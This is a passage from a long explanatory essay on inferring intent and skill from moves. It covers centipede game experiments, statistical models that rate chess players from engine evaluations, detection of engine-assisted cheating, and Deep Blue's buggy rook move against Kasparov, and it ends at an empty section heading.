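Forward induction treats a surprising move as a sign of what the player intends. Suppose Ann turns down a guaranteed 10 to play a game that could give her either 15 or 5, depending on what she and Bob each choose. Bob should expect her to aim for the 15, since otherwise she would have taken the 10. *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2001) formalises this reasoning with the notion of strong belief. Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational if he keeps believing it for as long as some rational plan fits what she has done.

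In the centipede game, a rational Ann might pass at turn 1 because she expects Bob to pass too. If Bob also thinks she can see that he would stop at turn 6, he can rule out her passing at turn 5, so she must be planning to stop at turn 3 or turn 5. If he thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that she is waiting for turn 5, he should pass at turn 2 and stop at turn 4, just before she would.

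But Bob can assume that Ann reasons further ahead than this. If she expected him to stop at turn 4, she would plan to stop at turn 3, so he should stop at turn 2. And if she expected that, she would have stopped at turn 1. Battigalli and Siniscalchi give conditions under which strong belief in rationality, applied at every step of this reasoning, leads to the backward-induction outcome. So forward induction doesn't give a single answer for a player who has just been surprised, because Bob's reply depends on how many steps of reasoning he thinks Ann used when she decided to pass.

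Ruth and Omar both saw White offer the knight and had to choose among the same explanations. Ruth inferred a type (a beginner) and Omar inferred a plan, but White could also have been a good player who made a mistake. The most likely explanation depends on how probable each one was before the move, and those probabilities can't be derived from a theorem.

### What players do

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) reported the first well-known test in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*. Students played a version of the game for money. McKelvey and Palfrey chose a game in which they expected the standard theory to do badly, and it did, with only about 5 per cent of games stopping at the first turn.

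McKelvey and Palfrey proposed that selfish players pass early on to imitate the occasional altruist. EconPort, an online economics resource, lists a second possibility, that people pass by mistake because they are experimenting or press the wrong key. On either account, a student who passes at turn 1 may understand the game very well.

Chess players seem ideal subjects for testing whether better reasoners stop sooner, because they practise working out what follows from each move. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had 211 pairs of chess players at tournaments in Spain play the game once, with the payoffs in the table above. The first player stopped at once in 69 per cent of pairs. An analysis of their data, *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), puts the same figure for students at 7.5 per cent.

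Palacios-Huerta and Volij also ran a laboratory experiment in which people played the game ten times. Chess players facing one another soon settled on stopping at the first turn. Students facing one another didn't, but when they faced chess players, the game ended at the first turn ten times as often, according to an earlier version of *Field Centipedes*. Facing a different opponent can't have made the students ten times better at backward induction, so much of the change must have come from what they expected their opponents to do.

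Levitt and colleagues repeated the tournament experiment as closely as they could at two large tournaments in the United States in 2008. Their 206 subjects couldn't see or identify their partners, but probably assumed their partners were also chess players. The researchers got almost the opposite result. The table shows the number of first players who stopped at turn 1.

| First player | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Levitt and colleagues |
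|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 26 of 26 | 0 of 16 |
| International Masters | 22 of 29 | 0 of 12 |
| All players | 69 per cent | 4 per cent |

In the American experiment, nearly half the games reached turn 5, where the first player could take $64. Of the 19 second players who reached turn 6, seven passed, although passing was certain to cost each of them $64. First players who passed at turn 1 earned $44.85 on average, while stopping there would have earned them $4. Given how the others played, passing earned more on average than stopping at every turn except the last.

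### A game that isolates backward induction

To find out whether these players could reason backward at all, Levitt and colleagues had the same pairs play a game called race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total that starts at zero. Whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10, and the other player gets nothing.

A player who brings the total to 90 is sure to win, because the opponent must then leave it between 91 and 99. By the same reasoning, a player who reaches 80 can always reach 90, and so on down to 10. The second player can therefore always win by bringing the total to the next multiple of ten on every turn. This works against any opponent, whether brilliant, generous or confused, so a player who wants the $10 doesn't need to form a view of the other's mind. The need to form such a view is what makes the centipede game so hard to interpret.

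In 57 per cent of these games, one player brought the total to 10 and then hit every later target, so a lucky first number wasn't enough to count. Grandmasters solved the game at their first opportunity half the time, compared with 37 per cent of players rated below 2,000. Grandmasters had only 16 opportunities, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

The players did much worse when they could add any number from 1 to 10. The winning totals are then 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and the first player wins by starting with 1. Only 13 per cent of games followed these totals from the first move, and nearly two-thirds remained unsolved until the total reached 78 or more. The reasoning is the same, but the targets are harder to notice than multiples of ten. Players who had already played the easier version solved the harder one by the total of 12 in nearly 30 per cent of games, roughly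 twice as often as those who started with the harder one. Even in a test designed to isolate backward induction, a poor result may mean only that the player hasn't yet spotted how the game works.

Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Ten of them were first players in the centipede game, and all ten passed at turn 1. Over the whole centipede game, the fifteen stopped at 5 of their 32 opportunities, or 16 per cent. The 87 players who did worst in the races stopped 15 per cent of the time. Those in between stopped about 30 per cent of the time, so stopping didn't rise steadily with skill at backward induction.

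### Judging ability from a pass

These figures give a likelihood ratio for an observer who sees someone pass at turn 1. In the American sample, all ten of the best backward reasoners passed, as did 53 of the 55 worst who had the chance. The ratio is about 1.04 in favour of a good reasoner, which is almost no evidence. Ten players are too few to rule out a modest difference. If a quarter of such players would stop, all ten would still pass about 6 per cent of the time. But all 17 first players in the next-best group also passed, so good reasoners at these tournaments are very unlikely to have stopped close to 69 per cent of the time.

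In the Spanish sample, no grandmaster passed, but about a quarter of the International Masters did, as did more than nine in ten of the students. If students and strong chess players were equally common to begin with, someone who passed was therefore much more likely to be a student. In the other experiment, however, the same early move was almost worthless as evidence of reasoning ability.

Even in Spain, the grandmasters' choice doesn't prove that they reasoned better than players who passed. Of the 26 grandmasters, 22 faced an opponent with no master's title. Eleven International Masters and Federation Masters, who rank one title lower, passed at turn 1. Eight got only 2 because their opponents stopped next, but the other three went on to take 16. The eleven averaged 5.8, more than the 4 they had turned down. Eleven cases are too few to show that passing was the better choice, but the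 grandmasters may have been too pessimistic about their opponents.

Nobody has satisfactorily explained why the two tournament experiments disagree. Levitt and colleagues suggest that chess players are used to cooperating, since they sometimes agree draws in advance or arrange to share prize money. One grandmaster told them that he would have stopped against an enemy but regarded the other player as a friend, and his game went to the end. But it isn't obvious why American players would be so much more used to such arrangements than players at Spanish tournaments. The additional race games don't explain the difference either. Players didn't know in advance that there would be other games, and among pairs who started with the centipede game, only about 2 per cent stopped at the first turn.

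A pass at turn 6 is especially informative because the player has no later move to predict. A player who gives up $64 there has misunderstood the payoffs or wants something besides his own money. Two of the fifteen perfect backward reasoners reached this turn, and both passed. They had shown they could solve a far harder problem, so generosity or a wish to repay the other player's trust is a more plausible explanation than misunderstanding. If people with such motives are common, a selfish player also has good reason to pass earlier.

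Other research gives more weight to limited reasoning. Levitt and colleagues cite Kawagoe and Takizawa, who found that one can predict centipede play well by assuming that people reason only a few steps ahead and expect others to reason less far. Cox and James (2015), in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, repeated the original experiment over ten rounds with changing partners. Play moved towards immediate stopping somewhat faster than it had in 1992. Players who change their behaviour over ten rounds may be learning to reason backward or just learning that other people stop, and we can't tell which from a record of when they stopped.

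Changing the payoffs helps more. McKelvey and Palfrey also worked with Mark Fey on a version in which the total payoff stays constant. Engineering & Science reported that Caltech students stopped so quickly in this version that it plotted the results for community-college students instead. A pass in this version is better evidence of weak reasoning, because a wish to make the pair richer can't explain it.

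## Measuring a chess player's strength from the moves

In chess, as in the constant-sum centipede game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so generosity rarely explains a bad move. Chess also gives an observer far more decisions to work with. Regan (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* that a professional might play only 50 games in a year, but with about 30 important decisions in each, those games contain 1,500 moves. An observer who could grade those moves should be able to judge a player's skill sooner than by looking at results.

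### From average error to the whole choice

In 2006 the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko graded the moves of the world chess champions with an engine called Crafty, which searched 12 half-moves ahead. For each move, they subtracted Crafty's score for the champion's move from its score for its own first choice, then averaged the differences, with some adjustment for how complicated the positions were. Capablanca had the smallest average error. *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, by Haworth, Biswas and Regan, lists this result among several surprising claims that need further study.

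An average error is easy to calculate, but it doesn't account for how hard each choice was. A player in check with only one legal reply gets a perfect mark for making it, and so does a player who finds the one saving move among thirty. Someone who seeks quiet positions may therefore make smaller errors than an equally good player who seeks complicated ones.

Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan, in *Skill Rating by Bayesian Inference*, used more of the engine's scores. They imagined a range of artificial players, each with a skill number. A player with skill zero picks at random among the engine's ten best moves, and players with higher numbers favour the better moves more strongly. They first treated each artificial player as equally likely to be the best match for a human, then updated those probabilities with Bayes' rule after every move. The estimated skill number rose steadily with Elo rating,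 from 1.07 for a group rated about 2,100 to 1.32 for a group rated about 2,700.

That is a rise of about 0.04 per 100 rating points, but estimates from single games varied by more than this. Among players rated about 2,400, the standard deviation of these estimates was equivalent to 100 to 160 points. On average, the losers of these games looked almost 190 points weaker than the winners, despite having the same ratings. The moves of one game are therefore a much better guide to how someone played that day than to how capable they are.

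### How Regan and Haworth's model works

Regan and Haworth built a model of how likely a player of a given skill is to choose each available move. The model starts with engine scores for all the reasonable moves. They had the engine Rybka 3 score up to 50 moves in each position, searching to a reported depth of 13 half-moves. This took six to eight hours of processor time per game.

The next step adjusts the scores for how far ahead or behind the player is. Measured in pawns, people make larger errors when one side has a big advantage. Haworth and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people may notice only relative differences, players who are winning may prefer safe moves to the sharpest ones, and engines may recognise a win more clearly once a position is lopsided. To allow for this, Regan and Haworth divide each small change in score by one plus the size of the advantage in pawns.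 If the best move scores v₀ and another move scores v, with both on the same side of zero, the scaled gap between them is

d = |ln(1 + |v₀|) − ln(1 + |v|)|

A drop from +2 to +1 gives a scaled gap of about 0.41, while a drop from 0 to −1 gives 0.69. If the two scores are on opposite sides of zero, the method scales each score's distance from zero separately and adds the results.

Two numbers describing the player then turn each gap into a weight:

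y = exp(−(d/s)^c)

The best move has a gap of zero, so its weight is 1. The player's sensitivity, s, is lower for better players, because a small s makes the weight fall quickly even for slightly inferior moves. The player's consistency, c, affects how often they make big mistakes. A high c sharply reduces the weight of moves whose gap is larger than s, so the player rarely chooses them.

Finally, the model converts the weights into probabilities. If p₀ is the probability of the best move, the probability of move i is

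pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ)

and p₀ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. Regan and Haworth also tried simply dividing each weight by the total, but this fitted the players' choices less well.

### Three moves and two players

Suppose a position has three moves, with scaled gaps of 0, 0.1 and 0.4 pawns. If the best move scores 0.00, the others score about −0.11 and −0.49. A stronger player has s = 0.10 and a weaker one has s = 0.16, both with c = 0.5. These values of s are close to those Regan and Haworth first found for players rated 2,400 and 1,900.

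| Scaled gap | Stronger player's weight | Stronger player's probability | Weaker player's weight | Weaker player's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

For the stronger player, the weights are 1, exp(−1) and exp(−2), so the probabilities are p₀, p₀^2.72 and p₀^7.39. These add up to 1 when p₀ is about 0.65.

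Seeing the poor move gives a likelihood ratio of about two to one in favour of the weaker player. The best move favours the stronger player by only 1.09 to one, so it takes about eight best moves to cancel one poor one. The middle move is almost no evidence either way.

If the player is the stronger of the two, each position of this kind multiplies the odds that they are by about 1.015 on average. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 therefore takes about 200 positions, or about seven games at 30 decisions each. In nearly one case in ten, the evidence from 200 moves by the stronger player would still favour the weaker one. These two players are 500 rating points apart, and distinguishing players only 100 points apart might take twenty times as many positions.

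### Fitting the model to real games

To find s and c for a group of players, Regan and Haworth lay the predicted probabilities of the moves in each position end to end on a scale from 0 to 1, with the best move first. In the example, the stronger player's best move covers the scale from 0 to 0.65, the next move covers 0.65 to 0.96, and the poor move covers the rest. They count each move played as one unit, spread evenly over that move's part of the scale. If the model is right, 30 per cent of the total over many positions should lie below 0.3, half should lie below 0.5, and so on. They choose the values of s and c that bring the results closest to these proportions.

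They had also tried the more usual approach of choosing the values that make the observed moves most probable. The model fitted this way badly mispredicted both how often players played the engine's first choice and how large their errors were. This suggests that the curve only roughly describes how people choose, so the likelihood ratios in the example are less exact than they look.

The data came from more than 6,000 games in which both players had ratings close to the same multiple of 100. Each rating group supplied about 5,000 to 25,000 moves. The table shows some of the results for 2006 to 2009.

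| Elo rating | Fitted s | Moves matching Rybka's first choice | Average scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 0.080 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2,400 | 0.100 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2,100 | 0.130 | 47.7% | 0.102 |
| 1,900 | 0.153 | 45.0% | 0.125 |
| 1,600 | 0.168 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

Judged by their moves, the groups fall in nearly the same order as their ratings, although players rated 1,800 did slightly better than those rated 1,900. But the rate of agreement with Rybka differs by only 13 percentage points between the top and bottom rows, which cover some of the best players in the world and good club players.

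Regan and Haworth concluded that there had been little or no inflation in chess ratings, and possibly some deflation. If ratings had inflated, as many chess players believe, a rating of 2,500 would mean less than it once did, and players with that rating would now make worse moves. The fitted s for players rated 2,500 hardly changed, from 0.091 in 1976–1979 to 0.092 in 1991–1994 and 0.093 in 2006–2009. For those rated 2,400, it fell from 0.103 to 0.100, a slight improvement. However, players in 2006 could prepare with strong engines, and any prepared moves left in the sample would improve their marks and could hide some inflation.

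### Turning moves into a rating

Regan converts a player's s and c into an Elo-style rating by working out the average scaled error that such a player would be expected to make on a fixed set of positions from world championship games:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × expected error

An expected error of 0.0749, for example, gives a rating of about 2,417. With a large sample, the results are close to the official ratings. Nearly 52,000 moves from some of the strongest tournaments ever played gave a rating of 2,742, while the players' average Elo rating was 2,760.

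Ratings based on few moves are much less reliable. In 1858 the American Paul Morphy beat Adolf Anderssen, the leading European player, by seven wins to two. Regan's method, using about 315 moves from each player, rates them almost the same, at 2,124 and 2,122, but his more cautious 95 per cent range for Morphy runs from 1,698 to 2,550.

The type of game also affects the rating. In the 1984 world championship match, Garry Kasparov's moves earned a rating of 2,487 over the first nine games and 3,042 over games 10 to 29. The two ranges don't overlap, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but nobody becomes 555 points stronger within weeks. All but one of the later games were draws, and Di Fatta and colleagues also found that players who drew appeared slightly stronger than players who won. Errors are easier to avoid when neither side is trying hard to create problems.

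Time pressure lowers performance even more. Haworth and colleagues report that sixty players at the 2013 World Blitz Championship, where games are played very fast, had an average rating of 2,611, but their moves were worse than those of a player rated 2,200 with plenty of time.

### Early moves and the judge's strength

These methods provide little information about early play because they mostly leave it out. Regan and Haworth skip the first eight turns of every game, and Di Fatta and colleagues skip the first twelve, so only Regan and Haworth would count White's knight offer on move ten.

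Players memorise openings, so someone who has learned ten moves of a standard opening can match an engine over those moves as well as a grandmaster does. But no fixed cut-off for excluding opening moves suits everyone. A grandmaster may still be following preparation on move twenty, while a novice may be thinking independently by move three, and skipping the novice's independent moves discards good evidence of their strength.

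The engine's strength also matters. Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka at depth 13 played at 2,650 to 2,700, about the same as their strongest group of players. Rybka therefore probably misjudged some of the moves it counted as errors in that group. Regan's formula also gives a rating of 3,571 to a player who always agrees with Rybka, although such a player would be no stronger than Rybka.

Suppose the three-move example has a fourth option, White's knight offer, and Rybka scores it at −2.00 without finding the line that justifies the sacrifice. Under the model, the stronger player would choose the offer about 7 times in a million and the weaker one about 8 times in 10,000. The offer would therefore count as evidence for the weaker player by about 120 to 1, which is a more extreme form of Ruth's mistake. If Rybka does find a forced win, its score will be above three pawns. Regan and Haworth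 exclude positions where either side is more than three pawns ahead, so White would still get no credit for the sacrifice.

The model also treats every move as a separate decision, although moves often belong to a plan. If White plays three quiet moves as part of one plan, and the engine wrongly gives each a scaled gap of 0.4, the evidence for a weaker player comes to about eight to one, even though White may have made only one decision. Regan thought that treating moves as independent was close enough for large samples from many games. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) corrects its results for the dependence between moves. This can make the margins of error more accurate, but it can't fix the engine's wrong evaluation of a plan.

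The 2024 version also has a third number for each player, related to how deeply the player thinks. It uses the engine's scores from shallower searches, because people are more likely to choose a bad move if it looks good at first. Regan fitted this version to games from 2010 to 2019, with players rated from about 1,025 to 2,825.

### Ismail's Game Intelligence score

Regan's ratings don't depend on who won. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, combines the moves with the result. The engine estimates how many points a player can expect from each position, and Ismail subtracts the total expected points lost through the player's moves from the result. A player who wins after losing 0.3 expected points gets 0.7, and one who draws without error gets 0.5. Ismail then rescales the scores, as in an IQ test, so that the average human scores 100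 and the standard deviation is 15.

A player's result already reflects her own real losses, so this score counts them twice:

raw score = starting value − 2 × own losses + opponent's losses

This is exact only if the engine's estimates never change during the game, but it shows the general pattern. A trap that gives up 0.1 raises the score only if it makes the opponent lose more than an extra 0.2. A player who only wants a better result would set the trap if the opponent's extra loss were more than 0.1. The score therefore gives some credit for moves aimed at a particular opponent, but less than a player who wants to win would.

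Ismail applied the score to more than 1.5 billion moves, most of them from ordinary games between humans. In world championship games, Magnus Carlsen came first with 161, ahead of Viswanathan Anand with 159, although both gave away about 0.4 points a game. In a larger set of elite games, Bobby Fischer, Carlsen and Kasparov all scored 157. Fischer gave away 0.75 points a game and Carlsen 0.66, so Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves led opponents to make more mistakes. Weaker opponents could also explain the pattern. Ismail doesn't adjust the grandmasters' scores for their opponents' ratings, arguing that ratings have inflated, but Regan and Haworth's results contradict that claim.

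Ismail also proves that players can't raise their expected score by choosing a move they think is worse, as long as they judge that move less accurately than the engine does. The score is therefore hard to manipulate, but it measures performance at chess, which is too narrow to call intelligence.

### Detecting computer help

Regan's model can also help detect players who secretly use an engine. Suppose a player rated 2,400 makes 200 moves in a tournament, each with a 52 per cent chance of matching the engine's first choice. The expected number of matches is 104, and the standard deviation is the square root of 200 × 0.52 × 0.48, or about 7. Haworth and colleagues say that an accusation has no statistical support unless the number of matches is at least 2.75 standard deviations above expectation. This player would reach that threshold with 124 matches.

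About three honest players in 1,000 would pass the mark by luck in any one tournament. If one player in 1,000 cheats, even a test that catches every cheat will flag about three honest players for each cheat. Like a positive test for a rare virus, passing the mark is a reason to investigate further.

If we judged players only by how often they matched an engine's choices, we would accuse some who couldn't have cheated. In an 1889 game, Max Weiss chose an engine's best move, or one equally good, 26 times in a row. Walter Browne, the grandmaster who struggled against Thompson's endgame table, did it 23 times in a row in 1980. Neither streak is suspicious under Regan's model, because the positions were unusually forcing and a strong human would have found most of the moves. Counting matches also misses careful cheats, who can lower their match rate without playing much worse by sometimes playing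 the engine's second choice.

Two players can match the engine's moves equally often overall, even if one plays well in easy positions and the other mainly in hard ones. In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) plot the difficulty of each position against the quality of the move and join the points in the order the moves were played. They expect that an honest player's line won't consistently circle in one direction. In their model of a cheat, a rise in difficulty leads to an excellent move one turn later, so the line tends to circle in one direction and enclose an area that they can measure.

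In simulations, the test detected blatant cheating 98 per cent of the time and subtle cheating hardly ever. But the players were artificial, and the one-turn delay is a questionable assumption, because a real cheat would probably get help in the hard position itself. Difficulty and quality would then rise together, and the line would have no consistent rotation. The method might still catch this, because it also compares difficulty with the running count of engine matches.

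An official who tests a player after every round gives an honest player many chances to fail by luck. Turk and Polson also address this problem, using a running score that has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever exceeding 100 if the player is honest, however often the official checks it. A running likelihood ratio has the same property.

### Estimating a rating with a neural network

A neural network can learn to estimate ratings without a chess engine or a formula for how people choose moves. Omori and Tadepalli (2024), in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, trained one on games from the website Lichess. It estimated the players' ratings from the moves and remaining clock times of a single game, with an average error of 182 points. Without the clock times, the error rose to 239 points. Guessing the average rating for every player gave an error of 346.

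An error of 182 points is still large, because a player rated that far above an opponent is expected to score about 74 per cent. The network's average error was lowest in slow games, at 151 points, partly because ratings varied less there.

In one game that Omori and Tadepalli describe, White put a knight where a bishop could take it, much as White did in front of Ruth and Omar. The network's estimate of White's rating fell only from 1,255 to 1,241, while the actual rating was 1,224. In another game, between players rated 2,922 and 3,163, it estimated ratings of 1,459 and 1,460. The network had few games by such strong players to learn from, and both estimates were close to the average rating of 1,514.

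The network estimates playing strength after every move, but it reads each game both forwards and backwards, so its estimate after move ten may depend on what happened on move thirty. To test how well strength can be estimated from the opening alone, one would have to give the network only those moves.

### Is there one scale of skill?

All these methods give each player a single number. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* questions this in a fictional dialogue that replies to a 2025 short story. In the story, Humman, a weak club player, insists that no top player is better than any other, since each has different strengths. Tessa replies that one could compare two players' likely moves in every position, and that the player whose moves are better in most positions is stronger overall.

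In the reply, apriiori agrees that Humman is wrong but criticises Tessa's comparison. Different engines rate the same move differently, and the best move can depend on the opponent. Elite players sometimes choose an opening that an engine scores 0.3 pawns worse because they expect the opponent to be unprepared. Players also influence which positions arise, so handling some opening badly doesn't matter if a player can avoid playing it and knows how to play against it.

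The dialogue gives no data on how often this happens, but the effect on a rating could be large. In an equal position, giving up 0.3 pawns is a scaled loss of about 0.26. Over 30 moves, that adds almost 0.009 to the average error. If that increase fed directly into Regan's formula, it would lower the rating for that game by roughly 135 points. Skipping the first eight turns reduces this unfairness, but it also leaves out the skill of choosing an opening to suit the opponent.

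A single scale cannot represent the relative strengths of players who beat one another in a cycle. Suppose Ana scores 70 per cent against Ben, Ben scores 70 per cent against Cleo, and Cleo scores 70 per cent against Ana. If they all play each other equally often, each scores 50 per cent overall, so their Elo ratings are equal. The ratings then predict an even score in every pairing and are wrong by 20 percentage points each time. Game theorists call such relations non-transitive, and the standard example is rock, paper, scissors.

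In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind studied how common such cycles are. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the number of cycles at each level. The top is wide among middling strategies and narrows towards perfect play. A perfect chess player always gets at least the result that perfect play by both sides would give, so no style can have an advantage over it. Human champions are far enough from perfect that cycles among them remain possible.

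Over large differences in skill, the evidence favours Tessa. Regan and Haworth's groups spanned 1,100 rating points and came out in almost the same order whether they used moves or results. Among players who are close in strength, the order can depend on the measure. Carlsen gave away less per game than Fischer, but Ismail's combined score doesn't separate them. Even Regan's model starts with more than one number for each player. Regan associates sensitivity with the strategic judgement of Anatoly Karpov and consistency with the tactical play of Mikhail Tal, both former world champions. Two players who differ in these ways can still have the same rating.

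## Judging a player stronger than yourself

Regan's method needs an engine at least about as strong as the players it grades. Ruth and Omar have no engine, and if Omar is right about the knight, White is far stronger than either of them. They would need White's skill to check White's moves, but they can have good evidence of White's strength without checking any of them.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

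In *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what a weak chess player can mean by saying that Garry Kasparov is better than a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. To predict either man's next move, the weak player can only choose the best move he can find, so believing that Kasparov is better doesn't change his prediction. It does change how he expects the game to end, because he thinks Kasparov is more likely to win than to draw or lose.

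Yudkowsky compares judging a stronger player to being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. His confidence depends on believing that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough to do it, and knows the streets. If any of these beliefs is false, the prediction may fail. Vera, the park hustler, plans well and knows chess, but anyone who bet on her to win her first game would have lost money because she didn't want to win it.

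According to Yudkowsky, the passenger doesn't even need to know where the journey starts. The starting position matters more in chess, because an opponent is working against the player. If Kasparov started without his queen, Mr G would be the favourite.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site about AI, describes an observer's uncertainty about what a stronger player will do. The term comes from the name of the novelist Vernor Vinge. An editor once told Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character. An observer who could predict a stronger player's every move could play just as well by making those moves herself. The exception is a game simple enough that the observer already knows the best play. In the race to 100, a child who has learned the winning totals can spot a genius's mistakes.

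### Why an odd move can be a good sign

Arbital uses a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Before each move Deep Blue makes, an observer writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. An imaginary player called RandomBlue then picks moves at random with those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

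Suppose she gives a strange rook move a 2 per cent chance of being played. If RandomBlue plays it, the move was picked at random and she had good reason to think it poor, so she expects RandomBlue to lose sooner. If Deep Blue plays it, Deep Blue calculated that it was better than every alternative, so she should expect Deep Blue to do better than she had thought.

Deep Blue might, however, have preferred the rook move because the other moves were worse than the observer realised. Arbital answers that the rook move had to beat all the alternatives, and she is unlikely to have overrated every one of them. This is convincing in a healthy position, where many moves look playable. In a losing position, every alternative may really be bad, and a strange move may just be the one that delays defeat longest.

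### The efficient agent

Yudkowsky uses the term "efficient agent" for a player whose odd moves always deserve this respect. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines it as an agent that makes no real error, within a given domain, that a given observer could systematically predict. The observer can't predict whether the agent's estimates will be too high or too low, and she can't think of a plan that would serve its goals better than the one it follows.

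An efficient agent can still be wrong, just as the price of a heavily traded share can turn out to have been much too high. But someone who claims to know whether the price will rise or fall by 10 per cent next month is almost certainly mistaken.

If an observer thinks move A is best but an efficient agent plays B, she should conclude that she missed a flaw in A or a merit in B, rather than that the agent blundered.

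This is nearly true by definition, so the hard part is knowing whether a particular player is efficient. The player must have the goal the observer thinks it has, be able to consider every useful plan she can, and judge those plans at least as well as she does. It must also be working properly when it moves. A record of beating people isn't enough to establish all of this.

Large companies can do things that no individual could, but Arbital denies that they are efficient. A company's share price often jumps when it sacks its chief executive or abandons a policy that investors had recognised as a mistake for years. Investors can profit from trading a mispriced share, which corrects the price, but they have no similar way to profit from correcting a bad business strategy, so the strategy can survive. One reader says in the comments that when Google Maps seems to be sending him on a stupid route,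 he puts the chance that the route really is stupid at about 40 per cent.

Efficiency is relative to an observer. Arbital advises ordinary players to treat a modern chess program as efficient, but makes an exception for a grandmaster with hours to think. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* adds that the observer must be working without a computer. It contrasts programs from 1985 and 2015. A decent amateur might have noticed that the 1985 program moved its queen more often than winning required, but can find no such habit in the 2015 program. The only explanation left for the newer program's move is "it moved there because that leads to a win." A program that is efficient relative to Ruth tonight may not be tomorrow, if she brings a stronger engine on her phone.

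### Deep Blue's last move in game one

Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue is the best-known case of someone apparently reading too much into a machine's odd move. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, lists the moves. By move 44 of the first game, Kasparov had a rook, a bishop and five pawns against two rooks and four pawns. By the usual piece values, Deep Blue was a pawn ahead. But two of Kasparov's pawns stood side by side, each two steps from becoming a queen, and his bishop protected one while his rook protected the other.

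Deep Blue moved a rook from the middle of the board to the far edge, where it attacked nothing and didn't stop Kasparov's pawns. Kasparov pushed one of them, and Deep Blue's team resigned.

In the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, Murray Campbell, one of the machine's engineers, tells Foo that Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible. At the last second, a bug made it switch to a different move, which Campbell calls random. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) summarises a similar account by Feng-hsiung Hsu, another of the programmers. Outside analysts disagreed about whether a mysterious move was weak or subtly strategic, until the programmers traced it to a bug that had stopped Deep Blue from playing the move it rated best. They fixed the bug only after game four. The article doesn't identify the move,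 but its account is consistent with Campbell's.

Campbell heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the rook move. His theory is that Kasparov came to overrate Deep Blue, and that this cost him the second game. Kasparov resigned that game when, according to analysis reported at the time, he could have forced a draw with repeated checks. Deep Blue had allowed this by moving its king to the wrong square. Campbell thinks Kasparov may have assumed the machine couldn't make such a mistake, but admits he doesn't know.

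Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo, with Kasparov's permission, that Kasparov called the theory ridiculous and said the move had no effect on how he played afterwards. Kasparov's website nevertheless repeats the story that he attributed the move to "superior intelligence".

In game two, Kasparov set a trap that computers usually fell into, and Deep Blue avoided it with a very strong move. Greengard's explanation is that Kasparov then gave the machine the benefit of the doubt and didn't believe it would have allowed a draw, though he would have tried for one against a human.

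In both explanations, Kasparov trusted his opponent's judgement over his own, and they differ only about which move led him to do so. If the reported draw was there, he gave up half a point by resigning. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½, so that half point would have tied it if the other results had stayed the same. Yet Kasparov had little reason to treat Deep Blue as efficient relative to himself, since he had beaten it the day before and had won their match the previous year 4–2.

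Deep Blue's rook move against Kasparov can't support Omar's claim that strong players look strange early on, because it was Deep Blue's last move of the game and its position was already lost.

### Fault or plan?

Kasparov's team had to judge whether the rook move was a fault or part of a plan they couldn't see. To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose a strong program has a fault on 1 move in 1,000, and that half of its faulty moves and 1 in 500 of its sound moves look senseless to an expert. The table shows how many moves of each kind would look senseless in a million moves. It also shows how many of those would lead to a prompt defeat, if half of the faulty ones and 1 in 20 of the sound ones do.

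| | All moves | Look senseless | Look senseless and lead to prompt defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Sound moves | 999,000 | 1,998 | about 100 |

When a move looks senseless, the chance that it is a fault is 500 out of 2,498, or about 20 per cent. A plan is the more likely explanation, but the chance of a fault is far too high to ignore. If the program then promptly loses, the chance of a fault rises to 250 out of 350, or about 71 per cent.

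The second step works only if a sound move would probably have avoided defeat, and Deep Blue was already losing. Suppose that in such a position defeat soon follows 95 per cent of faults and 90 per cent of sound moves. Seeing a defeat then raises the chance that the move was a fault only from 20 to about 21 per cent. Kasparov's team could therefore learn almost nothing about the rook move from the resignation.

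They could have learned more from their night of analysis, because their failure to find any logic in the move was itself good evidence that there wasn't any. Suppose a team of that strength, given a whole night, would find the point of a sound move nine times in ten. Finding none is then ten times as likely after a fault as after a sound move, which again raises the chance of a fault to about 71 per cent.

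The result also depends heavily on how often the player has faults, even if the other numbers stay the same. If the rate is 1 move in 20, as it might be for a club player, a senseless-looking move is a fault about 93 per cent of the time. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, it is a fault about 0.25 per cent of the time, rising only to about 2.4 per cent if the player promptly loses. So Ruth and Omar can both be right to read the same move differently in different players.

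But an average error rate can mislead, because errors may not be spread evenly. A program might make almost no errors in ordinary positions but make them constantly in one rare kind of position.

### Fortresses

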